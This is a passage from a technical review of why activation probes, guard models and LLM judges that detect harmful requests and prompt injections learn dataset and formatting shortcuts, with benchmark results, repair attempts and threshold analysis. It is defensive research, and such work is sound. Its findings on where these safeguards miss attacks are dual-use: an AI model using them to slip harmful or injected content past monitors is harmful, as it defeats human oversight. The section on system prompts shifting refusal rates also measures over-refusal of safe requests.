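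Defenses made by fine-tuning whole models can have the same problem as probes. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that they often respond to whether text looks like an attack instead of to its intent.

### What the training data rewarded

Wang and colleagues' experiments show that probes can learn superficial patterns from training data like theirs, but not that this is inherent to probing, as they conclude. Their harmful and harmless prompts came from different sources, written by different people for different purposes, so a probe could get a perfect score using vocabulary, phrasing or typical length, without detecting harm. The activations could still have contained a harm signal that the probe didn't use.

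Several further comparisons in the paper do not settle whether the probes detect harm or wording. Wang and colleagues trained probes on the first, middle and last layers of each model, always with Alpaca as the harmless set and one benchmark, BeaverTailsEval, as the harmful set. Recall on AdvBench was between 23% and 46% at every layer, so a poor choice among those three layers does not explain the failure. But the training data stayed the same, so training rewarded the use of wording at all three layers. The first-layer probes reached 94% to 98% on familiar data, although a model has done very little processing of context by that point. This suggests that individual words or punctuation were nearly enough to tell the sources apart.

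Changing the type of classifier does not solve the problem either. A support vector machine, a logistic regression and a small neural network all scored 99% on familiar data but only about 23% to 30% on the cleaned sentences. On the reworded sentences, the neural network scored 90% and the support vector machine 83%. A more flexible classifier can draw a more complicated boundary, but nothing in training pushes it to detect harm when an easier clue already works.

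Wang and colleagues also compared probes on each chat model with probes on its base version, which has had no safety training. They again trained the probes on Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval. On AdvBench, the chat version's probes did slightly better for one model and slightly worse for the other two.

A plot of the activations shows harmful sentences and their cleaned versions close together, with prompts from unfamiliar datasets in separate clusters. This doesn't establish that the activations lack information about harm. The plot uses principal component analysis, which shows the directions in which the activations vary most. Topic and phrasing can dominate those directions, while harm occupies a direction with less variation that a suitably trained probe could still detect.

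When Wang and colleagues asked the same three models whether a prompt was harmful, the models were right 96.5% to 100% of the time on each of four datasets, including AdvBench and HarmBench, so they can recognize these prompts as harmful. But a model asked to judge a prompt processes it differently from a model about to answer it, so this result is not direct evidence about the activations that the probes read. The comparison also left out XSTest and the cleaned sentences, where word choice would have helped less.

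In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) measured how much probes improve when the model is asked to classify the user's message. They trained the probes on many datasets at once and tested them on held-out datasets, a setting in which Fomin had earlier found AUC losses of 8 to 16 points. Adding a short classification instruction raised the AUC on HarmBench from 81 to 91 out of 100 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On average, an instruction to choose between the meaningless labels A and B worked about as well as one that used "malicious" and "benign". Asking for a classification evidently changes the activations in a way that helps the probe. David and Fomin do not claim that their probes detect harm itself.

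### Separating the data from the activations

A direct test would train two probes of the same type on the same layer of the same model, changing only the training data. The first would use harmful and harmless prompts from different sources, as in Wang and colleagues' study. The second would use a matched set of the same size, in which every sentence pattern and alarming word appears equally often in harmful and harmless prompts. Both probes would then classify new harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes whose sentence patterns and alarming words appear in neither training set.

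If the second probe did much better, that would suggest the activations contained a usable harm signal and that training on the original data had not led the first probe to use it. If the second probe also failed, even though the same model could judge the same prompts correctly when asked, the signal would probably be missing from those activations or be in a form the probe could not read. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* uses a similar design for probes meant to detect whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. It varies the format and purpose of prompts separately in a two-by-two dataset and finds that the probes mostly respond to format.

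Tsatsos carried out part of the experiment for harmful requests. He trained probes on XSTest, where the alarming words appear in both safe and unsafe prompts, and tested them on prompt types held out from training. Across four models the probes had an AUC of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. The activations therefore contained information about the label that simple counts of words and letters did not capture.

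The advantage shrank on prompts from OR-Bench, another benchmark of alarming but harmless requests that also includes a toxic set. The same probes had an AUC of 0.67 to 0.84 there, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. They flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and 29% to 42% of the harmless ones that sounded harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. The probes had evidently learned to detect how dangerous a request sounds as well as whether it is dangerous. Each probe was trained on only 450 prompts, and OR-Bench's labels come from automated moderation, so these results do not show the best that matched training could achieve.

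Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, come closest to the full comparison, although their probes detect prompt injection rather than harmful requests. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an agent will read. Probes are usually trained to distinguish the moment when an agent reads an injection from other moments in the same attacked run. On such data, a classifier given only seven numbers about position in the conversation and text length reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98.

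Kale and Vishwanath added two main kinds of harmless example to the training data. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the injection. A "look-alike" has the attack's formatting but contains a harmless notice. They trained the same type of classifier with and without these examples, on six models. The table shows the median share of cases flagged at a threshold of 0.5, in applications used for training and in new ones.

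| Test case | Familiar apps, usual data | Familiar apps, matched data | New apps, usual data | New apps, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin (harmless) | 59% | 17% | 39% | 6% |
| Look-alike (harmless) | 95% | 11% | 81% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 81% | 33% | 58% | 15% |
| Attack without special formatting | 97% | 96% | 89% | 58% |

In familiar applications, the new data removed most of the false alarms and barely reduced detection. The activations had contained enough information to tell an injection from a harmless look-alike, but the probe had not learned to use it from the usual training data. In new applications, false alarms also fell, but the probe flagged a smaller share of plainly worded attacks.

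Matching the examples helped more than simply adding harmless ones. In a separate comparison on familiar applications, adding clean twins cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of harmless moments from other positions cut them only to 45%. Clean twins and look-alikes each corrected mainly the shortcut they were designed for. Adding only clean twins left 89% of look-alikes flagged, and adding only look-alikes left 37% of twins flagged.

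Developers can match training data only on the shortcuts someone has thought of, and even the combined data left related shortcuts in place. The look-alikes in training all used one attack template. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices in two other templates, such as one that begins with "TODO:", the improved probe flagged 49% of them in familiar applications, compared with 11% in the template it had trained on. The simulated attacks also reuse the same bank account or email address within an application, so the probe may have learned to recognize some of those strings.

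He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, study probes for requests about chemical and biological weapons, where legitimate experts use much of the same vocabulary as attackers. Earlier probes raised false alarms on technical terms even when trained on a large amount of harmless scientific text. He and colleagues argue that the way these probes combine their scores contributes to the problem along with the training data, because a few high-scoring tokens can determine the verdict for a whole conversation. The same emphasis on the highest scores lets a probe find a short attack in a long prompt, so protection against dilution can make a probe more sensitive to trigger words.

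Their alternative averages the eight highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens and, during training, penalizes uneven scores in harmless conversations. It raised recall by about 36% over strong earlier probes at a false-positive rate of 1%. Because the windows overlap, a single alarming word can fall within all eight, so averaging alone does not guarantee that the evidence comes from several places. The persistent false alarms could also come from a fault in the data. Adding harmless biology text makes technical terms less predictive of harm, but the terms still help predict it unless the harmless examples closely match the harmful ones.

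## Recognizing the dataset in place of the attack

Phrasing and trigger words are clues within a single prompt. A benchmark built from many datasets adds another clue, because each dataset has its own layout and often only one label. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works at the security company Zenity, measured how much classifiers gain from this clue, using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts.

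About 47% of the prompts are attacks, meaning harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections or attempts to extract secrets. Six datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text. Every prompt in Mosscap, for example, is an attack and comes with the same system message, which gives the model a secret password to protect. Enron is an archive of company emails, all labelled harmless. A classifier can label both sets perfectly by recognizing the password message and the email layout.

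A classifier that recognized only which dataset a prompt came from, and always answered with that dataset's more common label, would be right on about 90% of the benchmark's prompts, based on each dataset's size and label mix. It would have no basis for judging prompts from any other source.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

This rule scores well in ordinary cross-validation, which splits the pooled prompts into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth. Every dataset therefore appears in both training and testing. In the leave-one-dataset-out test, Fomin trained on all datasets but one, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. He merged two password datasets that share a system message, leaving 17 datasets.

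The main classifier was a linear probe on the activations at the last token of the user's message. Fomin trained it on four language models.

| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe scored the harmless prompt above the attack in about 1 in 250 pairs in cross-validation, and in about 1 in 11 when the test dataset was left out of training. A larger model did not remove the problem. In the leave-one-dataset-out test, accuracy was 83.0% for Llama-3.3-70B and 82.3% for the best layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

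A dataset that contains only attacks has no AUC of its own, so Fomin pooled the scores from all the left-out datasets. Those scores come from 17 separately trained probes. If one probe gives generally higher scores than another, the pooled AUC can fall even though each probe ranks its own prompts well.

### Large differences between datasets

Six of the datasets have an official test set, so Fomin could compare accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar sources. The two columns use different samples of each dataset.

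| Dataset | Share of attacks | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

When Enron was left out of training, the share of its emails falsely flagged rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. A likely reason is that the main remaining source of emails was LLMail, a dataset in which every email carries an injection, so the probe learned to treat an email layout as a sign of attack. When LLMail was left out instead, the probe caught 71% of its attacks, and it may have missed the rest because it had learned to treat an email layout as a sign of harmless text.

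The probe's results also differed greatly between datasets with similar content. It caught 91% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 43% of those in HarmBench. Among datasets of injections hidden in outside material, it correctly classified 99% of the examples in InjecAgent and 63% of those in BIPIA, where 95% of the examples are attacks.

The InjecAgent result is less reassuring than it looks, because a probe that flagged every tool log would also catch all of InjecAgent. InjecAgent's prompts are tool logs, while the all-harmless datasets contain emails and ordinary instructions but no tool logs. In the same test on Qwen-3.5-2B, the probe caught none of the InjecAgent prompts. When a layout is absent from training, the probe's verdict may depend on where that layout happens to fall in a particular model's activations.

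The choice of layer and token had similarly uneven effects. Accuracy on BIPIA was 63% at the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B and 14% six layers earlier, while accuracy on InjecAgent was slightly higher at the earlier layer. Reading the final token of the whole input instead of the user's last token raised recall on HarmBench from 43% to 65% but lowered it on LLMail from 71% to 29%.

A fixed threshold of 0.5 explains some of the spread. The threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 on BIPIA and Deepset to 0.73 on jayavibhav. But on BIPIA the AUC was only 0.655, so no threshold would have cleanly separated the attacks from the harmless prompts.

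In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) ran a leave-one-dataset-out test of their own detector on 16 public benchmarks. The detector performed far below its average on one benchmark, and they attribute this to the benchmark's role-playing structure, which the other datasets lack.

### What changes along with the dataset

Leaving out a dataset can change the topic, the kind of attack, the writers and the labelling rules along with the format, so the gap of 8 to 16 points is not an estimate of the effect of format alone.

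HiddenLayer, a security company, lists the jayavibhav dataset, which had the largest gap, under "Use With Caution" in its guide *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets*. Random labelling errors probably don't explain the gap, since they would also have lowered the 94.5% accuracy on the dataset's own test set. An unusual but consistent labelling rule is more likely, because a classifier could learn it from this dataset but not from others.

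Fomin also checked whether single-label datasets alone produce the gap. Accuracy fell by an average of 12.5 points across five datasets with both labels, excluding BIPIA, so the problem also affects tests on mixed datasets. The single-label datasets may still contribute to the gap, because they remained in the training data and could have led the probe to rely on layout.

The test can also be too lenient if a dataset closely related to the left-out one stays in training. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, average accuracy on the two fell from 71% to 45%. For jailbreaks and hidden injections, leaving out the whole category lowered performance by only about one point more than leaving out one dataset at a time.

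### Tracing a classifier's features to their datasets

To find out what the classifier had learned, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero. The autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are nonzero at a typical token. Researchers use sparse autoencoders because a single feature often matches a recognizable concept, such as role-play or non-English text.

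Fomin trained a linear classifier on these features and recorded the weight $w_j$ that it gave to each feature $j$. He then retrained it without each dataset $i$ in turn, which gave new weights $w_j^{(-i)}$. The retention of a feature is its lowest ratio of new weight to old:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier. Its weight is 1.9 when the classifier is trained without dataset A, 2.2 without dataset B and 0.3 without dataset C. The ratios to the full weight are 0.95, 1.10 and 0.15, and the retention is the lowest of these, 0.15. Most of the feature's weight therefore depended on having dataset C in training. A negative ratio means that the feature switched from indicating an attack to indicating harmless text, or the reverse.

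Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B, and 22 of 50 (44%) were on Gemma-3-27B. He traced 11 of the 14 Llama shortcuts to three datasets that contain only attacks, including six to Mosscap.

The share depends heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, it was 14% at a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% at 0.7. It also rose from 25% among the top 20 features to 43% among the top 200.

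Eight of the 14 shortcuts were active about as often on harmless prompts as on attacks, so a simple count would have shown that they were poor evidence. The other six were active at least 1.5 times as often on attacks and looked useful until Fomin removed a particular dataset. One of them kept only 3% of its weight without the jayavibhav dataset. This split also depends heavily on the cutoff, since only one shortcut would have looked useful at a ratio of 2 instead of 1.5.

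Retention can also be low because several features carry nearly the same information. Retraining can then move weight from one feature to another without much effect on the verdicts, so a feature can lose most of its weight even though the classifier still relies on the information it carries. The classifier in this analysis is also weaker than the main probe, with a leave-one-dataset-out AUC of 0.838 on Llama.

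Fomin found more direct evidence that the activations contain information about the source dataset. A classifier trained to predict the dataset from the sparse features was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among the 18 datasets. With the raw activations used by the main probe, accuracy was 89.1%. If the attack classifier uses this information, removing it should improve results on unfamiliar datasets.

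### Seven repairs and their results

Fomin tried seven standard methods for making a classifier depend less on the source of its data. He did not test invariant risk minimization. The table gives the change in leave-one-dataset-out accuracy. He applied the last method to Gemma-3-27B and the others to Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | What it does | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training | Learns a representation that hides the dataset | +0.4 |
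| Subspace projection | Deletes 16 directions that identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting by inverse size | Gives every dataset equal total weight | −1.0 |
| Weighting by inverse square root of size | Partly evens out the datasets | −0.5 |
| Category weighting | Evens out the kinds of attack | −0.8 |
| Class balancing | Evens out attacks and harmless prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Zeroing shortcut features | Deletes the 22 shortcuts found on Gemma | +0.7 |

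None of these changes is large compared with the losses on individual datasets. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) likewise reports that carefully tuned ordinary training matched or beat the special methods on seven datasets.

**Domain-adversarial training** uses three connected parts. An encoder $g$ turns the activations into a new representation, a classifier $h$ uses it to detect attacks, and an adversary $d$ uses it to name the dataset. Training adjusts the encoder to help the attack classifier and hinder the adversary:

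$$\min_{g,h}\;\max_{d}\;\left[L_{\text{attack}}(h \circ g) - \lambda\, L_{\text{dataset}}(d \circ g)\right]$$

Each $L$ is an average loss, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training penalizes information about the dataset. The average gain was 0.4 points, but results on individual datasets changed much more, including a gain of 13 points on BIPIA and a loss of 9 on Mosscap. Fomin found no setting that both improved average accuracy and gave stable results across repeated runs.

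When each dataset has only one label, tuning cannot remove the conflict between hiding which dataset a prompt came from and detecting attacks. Suppose the encoder gives prompts from Mosscap and Enron the same distribution in the new representation. Any classifier that uses this representation will then flag the same share $p$ of both. It will miss $1-p$ of the Mosscap attacks and falsely flag $p$ of the Enron emails, so the two error rates add up to 1, as they would with random guessing.

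Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a general version for two datasets $S$ and $T$:

$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge \frac{1}{2}\left(d(Y_S,Y_T) - d(Z_S,Z_T)\right)^2$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate on a dataset, $Y$ its labels and $Z$ its representation. The distance $d$ runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The result applies when the labels differ at least as much as the representations. For Mosscap and Enron, the label distance is 1. If the encoder completely hides which dataset an input came from, the representation distance is 0 and the two error rates must add up to at least one half. The exact sum in this case is 1, which is higher because the bound is not the tightest possible.

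The same problem appeared when Zhao and colleagues trained networks to read digits from several image collections with different label shares. Accuracy on the new collection rose quickly, then declined as adversarial training continued. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) describes such methods as fundamentally flawed when label shares differ. An adversary that tried to tell datasets apart within attacks and within harmless prompts separately would avoid this particular conflict.

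**Subspace projection** deletes information directly. Fomin trained a linear classifier to name the dataset, found the 16 directions in the activations that contributed most to its answers, and removed them before training the attack probe. If the columns of $V$ are those directions, an activation $x$ becomes

$$x' = x - VV^{\top}x$$

Removing the selected directions lowered accuracy by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02 points on average, so the loss came from the particular directions removed. Recall rose by 21 points on LLMail and fell by 34 on InjecAgent.

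The loss makes sense if some of the directions that identify a dataset also help identify attacks. A simplified model has two numbers per prompt. The first is 1 for an attack and −1 for harmless text, and the second is 1 for a tool log and −1 for a plain question. In the training data, most attacks are tool logs and most questions are harmless. A classifier that separates the two datasets may use the sum of the two numbers, and projection removes that sum.

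| Prompt | Before projection | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| Attack in a tool log | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Attack as a question | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Harmless tool log | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Harmless question | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |

The first number separated attacks from harmless text perfectly before projection, but projection maps an attack in a tool log and a harmless question to the same point, so no classifier can tell them apart afterwards.

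Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even under favorable conditions. When the concept to be removed, such as the source of a text, correlates with the label of interest, a classifier trained to detect the concept can also use the label's features, even if the concept's own features identify it perfectly. Projection then damages the label's features too. In their experiments, the damage grew with the correlation until some classifiers did no better than guessing.

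Fomin's measurements fit this account. About 9.2% of the attack probe's weight, measured by its size as a vector, lay in the 16 deleted directions, whereas a random set of 16 would contain about 0.4%. The overlap is evidence that the two kinds of information share directions, but it doesn't show how much of the probe's performance on familiar data came from recognizing the source.

Reweighting and class balancing do not fix the underlying problem. Changing how much each Mosscap prompt counts does not add a harmless prompt with the same system message, so the layout still predicts the label perfectly within that dataset. Class balancing could help even less because Fomin's standard probe already used it.

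Zeroing the shortcut features gave the best result, but only on Gemma. On Llama, zeroing the 14 features changed the average AUC on mixed datasets from 0.867 to 0.866. Performance improved by 2.8 points on deepset and fell by 2.4 on jayavibhav.

Fomin attributes the tiny change to redundancy. If ten features respond to an email layout, deleting one leaves nine that carry the same information. Fomin also deleted only those of the top 50 features that failed one cut-off, out of more than 131,000 features in total. The classifier could therefore still rely heavily on dataset clues spread across many features. The gap could equally well have another cause, such as unfamiliar kinds of attack, so Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause it.

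Changing the training data would give clearer evidence than deleting features. The data could include harmless prompts with Mosscap's system message or attacks written as Enron-style emails. Like the clean twins used to train prompt-injection probes, these examples would break the link between layout and label.

The retention scores may still be useful for explaining verdicts. Fomin multiplied each feature's contribution to a verdict by its retention score, which ranks dataset-dependent features lower. This changed the top 20 features for 98% of 1,000 sampled prompts. He has not tested whether people find the new explanations more useful.

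### How much depends on the judge's instructions

A general model acting as judge needs no training on the benchmark, so it can't learn these layouts from it. But its results can depend on how its instructions describe the task. Fomin tested Llama-3.1-8B with four versions of its instructions on 10,054 prompts from three datasets of hidden injections and three of harmless text.

| Classifier | Recall on hidden injections | False-positive rate |
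|---|---|---|
| Judge, basic instructions | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Judge, instructions name hidden injections | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Judge, three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Judge, told to act as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |
| Probe, dataset left out | 68.2% | 3.4% |

Naming the attack improved both numbers, so better instructions can do more than make a judge stricter. The security-analyst version mostly just made it stricter. It flagged 41% of the ordinary instructions in the OpenOrca dataset and 91% of the harmless emails in BIPIA. A judge that flags nearly every email will also catch nearly every injected one, so its 93% recall is poor evidence that it recognized the injections. Llama-3.1-8B is a small, old model, and current judges may depend less on how their instructions are worded.

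Specialized guards' detection rates also varied with the kind of attack. Llama Guard 3 caught 97% of harmful requests but 27% of hidden injections, with a false-positive rate of 3.0%. At the same false-positive rate, the probe caught 64% of harmful requests and 60% of hidden injections. Neither Llama Guard nor Prompt Guard 2, Meta's detector for injections and jailbreaks, could process InjecAgent, because their input formats don't support tool definitions.

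### Public prompts and new prompts

The leave-one-dataset-out test requires retraining, which outsiders usually cannot do with a company's guard. A simpler check is to test the guard on newly written prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B's accuracy fell by only 6.5 points.

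Accuracy is misleading here because about 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. A guard that passes almost everything will therefore lose accuracy on the new set even if its recall stays the same. Young's totals are enough to calculate recall within narrow limits. The ranges below cover every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts.

| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
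|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard and WildGuard lost most or much of their recall, but Llama Guard 3 lost 26 points of accuracy with little or no change in recall. Granite Guardian's loss was small, but that is not strong evidence that it generalizes well, because it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in each set. It also answered the prompt instead of classifying it in 11% of its responses.

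Young suggests that contamination may explain the losses, meaning the guards had trained on the public prompts or close copies of them, but he acknowledges that the study can't prove this. Public jailbreaks have circulated for years, and a guard that had memorized them would show the pattern seen with Qwen3Guard.

The new prompts are also harder. Many public prompts ask openly for something harmful, such as malware. The new ones present requests as business or research, and some are harmful only under a particular policy. One asks for a refund after the return period because of a death in the family. Another asks which household chemicals people should never mix. A guard trained on a general list of harms has good reason to pass both. Young's two annotators agreed closely on such labels, but a guard's policy may not cover the same cases.

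A separate test by Young makes it less likely that Qwen3Guard depends on the format of its instruction template. He replaced the template with six others, and the model's accuracy stayed between 85.8% and 86.8%. ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% in the same test. But the template surrounds every prompt in the same way, so Qwen3Guard's stability is little evidence of how it handles changes in users' phrasing.

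In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) examined contamination more directly by searching the published training data of prompt-injection detectors. PIGuard caught 95.1% of injections in BIPIA but only 2.1% in AgentDojo, with thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless inputs in each. Its training data contained 1,116 full BIPIA inputs, including most of the text attacks from one half of the benchmark and none from the other. The 95.1% figure is for the unseen half, and including the other half raised it only to 97.9%, so memorized attacks explain little of PIGuard's success on BIPIA. A better explanation is that PIGuard was trained on the same kinds of emails, tables and code answers.

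PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks in InjecAgent, but as short prompts. Liu placed all 62 inside tool outputs from τ-bench, a customer service simulation. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an attack it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine. The small difference means little with only nine attacks in the second group, but there is no sign that training on an attack's text helped once its surroundings had changed.

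Horizon-Labs' detector did best on both agent benchmarks, catching 82% of injections in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench. Liu searched five public datasets used to train it and found no attack text from either benchmark, but the datasets did contain injections planted in documents and tool outputs. Only these two detectors had enough published data for Liu to examine, and they differ in more than their training data. The comparison therefore supports the idea that input format matters, but can't separate its effect from those of the other differences.

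Applying this approach to Young's results would require two more sets of prompts. One would contain new requests in the style of the public datasets, where lower recall would suggest contamination. The other would contain the public requests rewritten in a business or research style, where lower recall would suggest an effect of the changed presentation or the added difficulty.

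## Whether the harm signal is lost or the threshold no longer fits

When a guard misses harmful requests in a new format, its scores may no longer separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Alternatively, the scores may still separate them but be lower overall, so that harmful requests fall below the threshold chosen for the old format. Recall drops in both cases, but the guard needs retraining in the first and a new threshold in the second.

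### Ten scores in three formats

Suppose a guard scores five harmful and five harmless requests in each of three formats and flags every score of 0.7 or more.

| Format | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | AUC | Recall at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.55 | 0.60, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.96 | 80% |
| Pasted document | 0.75, 0.60, 0.50, 0.45, 0.25 | 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.08, 0.05 | 0.96 | 20% |
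| Tool log | 0.75, 0.45, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.55, 0.40, 0.35, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.52 | 20% |

For questions and documents, the harmful request scores higher in 24 of the 25 possible pairs, for an AUC of 0.96. For tool logs, it scores higher in 13 of 25, which is about chance.

Recall is 20% for both documents and tool logs. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 restores it to 80% for documents with no false alarms. For tool logs, reaching 80% requires a threshold of 0.2, which also flags four of the five harmless requests. Rescaling the tool-log scores would not raise the AUC, which depends only on their order, so the guard needs training that changes the order.

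A new threshold does not always restore recall, even when the AUC is high. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports a monitor with an AUC of 0.957 that caught only 64% of its targets at a threshold set for 5% false positives. A more practical test than AUC is to reset the threshold in the new format so that the false-positive rate matches the old one, and then measure recall. Any recall this recovers was lost because the old threshold no longer fit, while the remaining loss comes from the classifier being worse at ranking harmful requests above harmless ones.

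Dilution can first make the threshold unsuitable and then, as more text is added, obscure the harm signal. In the earlier example of a probe that averages over tokens, a harmful request followed by 500 tokens of code scored −0.55, while code alone would score −1. A threshold between those scores would still catch the request if scores for ordinary code varied little. With 50,000 tokens of code, the score is −0.995, and normal variation would hide the remaining difference of 0.005.

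### A new threshold from ten labelled pairs

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested chat guards on descriptions of possible regulatory violations, such as a company keeping personal data too long. At their original thresholds, the guards flagged only 8% to 22% of violations. Qwen3Guard had an AUC of 0.908 and WildGuard had an AUC of 0.875. Fitting a new threshold on ten labelled pairs raised F1 from 0.16 to 0.80 for Qwen3Guard and from 0.12 to 0.72 for WildGuard.

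Half of these cases are violations, so a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.67. Against that baseline, Qwen3Guard's recovery is substantial, but WildGuard's is less impressive than its F1 suggests. The guards also did not apply the rules, since removing or replacing the relevant rule made no difference to accuracy. A classifier that only counted words had an AUC of 0.896. The guards' scores in the new domain mostly reflected how much a case sounded like a violation.

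The researchers' activation probe had both problems, depending on how much the new data differed from its training data. When it was moved between 20 regulatory areas, its average AUC fell only from 0.952 to 0.943. But a threshold set for 5% false positives in one area produced 26% to 31% false positives in the worst cases in other areas. Between regulatory data and general safety data, the AUC fell to 0.55 in one direction and 0.48 in the other, which is close to chance, so no threshold could have helped.

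### Response bias and discriminability

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no decisions, gives each problem its own number. Discriminability, written $d'$, is the distance between the scores of harmful and harmless cases in standard deviations. The criterion, $c$, measures response bias, and a higher value means more reluctance to flag. With recall $H$ and false-positive rate $F$,

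$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

where $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A recall of 80% with 10% false positives gives a $d'$ of 2.12 and a $c$ of 0.22. If recall drops to 50% and false positives to 1.7%, $d'$ is still 2.12, but $c$ rises to 1.06. The classifier discriminates as well as before and has only become more reluctant to flag. These formulas assume that both groups have normally distributed scores with equal spread, which is often untrue of guards whose scores bunch near zero and one.

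In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) applied the theory to refusals by 13 chat models. They kept the users' requests fixed and varied the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. The 72 system prompts covered eight priorities, such as answering directly or refusing harmful requests, at three levels of clarity.

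The criterion averaged 0.55 under prompts that put answering first and 0.30 under prompts that put refusal first, and it was lower under the refusal-first prompts for every model. For a model with a discriminability ($d'$) of 2.4, that drop means refusing about 82% of unsafe requests instead of 74%, and 7% of safe ones instead of 4%. After accounting for differences due to the model and to clarity, the choice of priority explained 29% of the variation in the criterion but only 8% of the variation in $d'$. Clearer instructions lowered the criterion from 0.51 to 0.36, while $d'$ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

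Gupta and Tanwisuth's results are indirect evidence about guards, because a refusal depends on how the model decides to reply as well as on whether it judges the request harmful. They also counted clarifying questions and safe alternatives as non-refusals, and they tested three frontier models on only 28 to 30 requests each. The larger effect on the criterion remained when they analysed only the ten fully tested models. Changing a judge's written instructions can likewise raise both recall and false alarms.

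### Robot instructions

Both problems appear in a test of harmful requests to robots. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) attached harmful reasons to five simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick. They worded each of 51 reasons in three ways, with the harm implied, stated as a fact or stated as the aim. They also added a harmless control. The robot model π0.5 cannot refuse because it outputs only movements, and it completed the task in at least 95% of runs in every condition.

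Probes on the language and vision-language models behind π0.5 separated harmful instructions from harmless ones almost perfectly. The probe that Karne and Balaji trained on π0.5 itself flagged only 12% to 16% of harmful instructions. Its AUC was lower than that of the vision-language model's probe by 0.20 for implied harm, 0.17 for stated harm and 0.03 for announced harm. It was therefore much worse at ranking harmful instructions above harmless ones when the harm was implied, but still ranked them well when the harm was announced, even though it flagged only 16% of those instructions.

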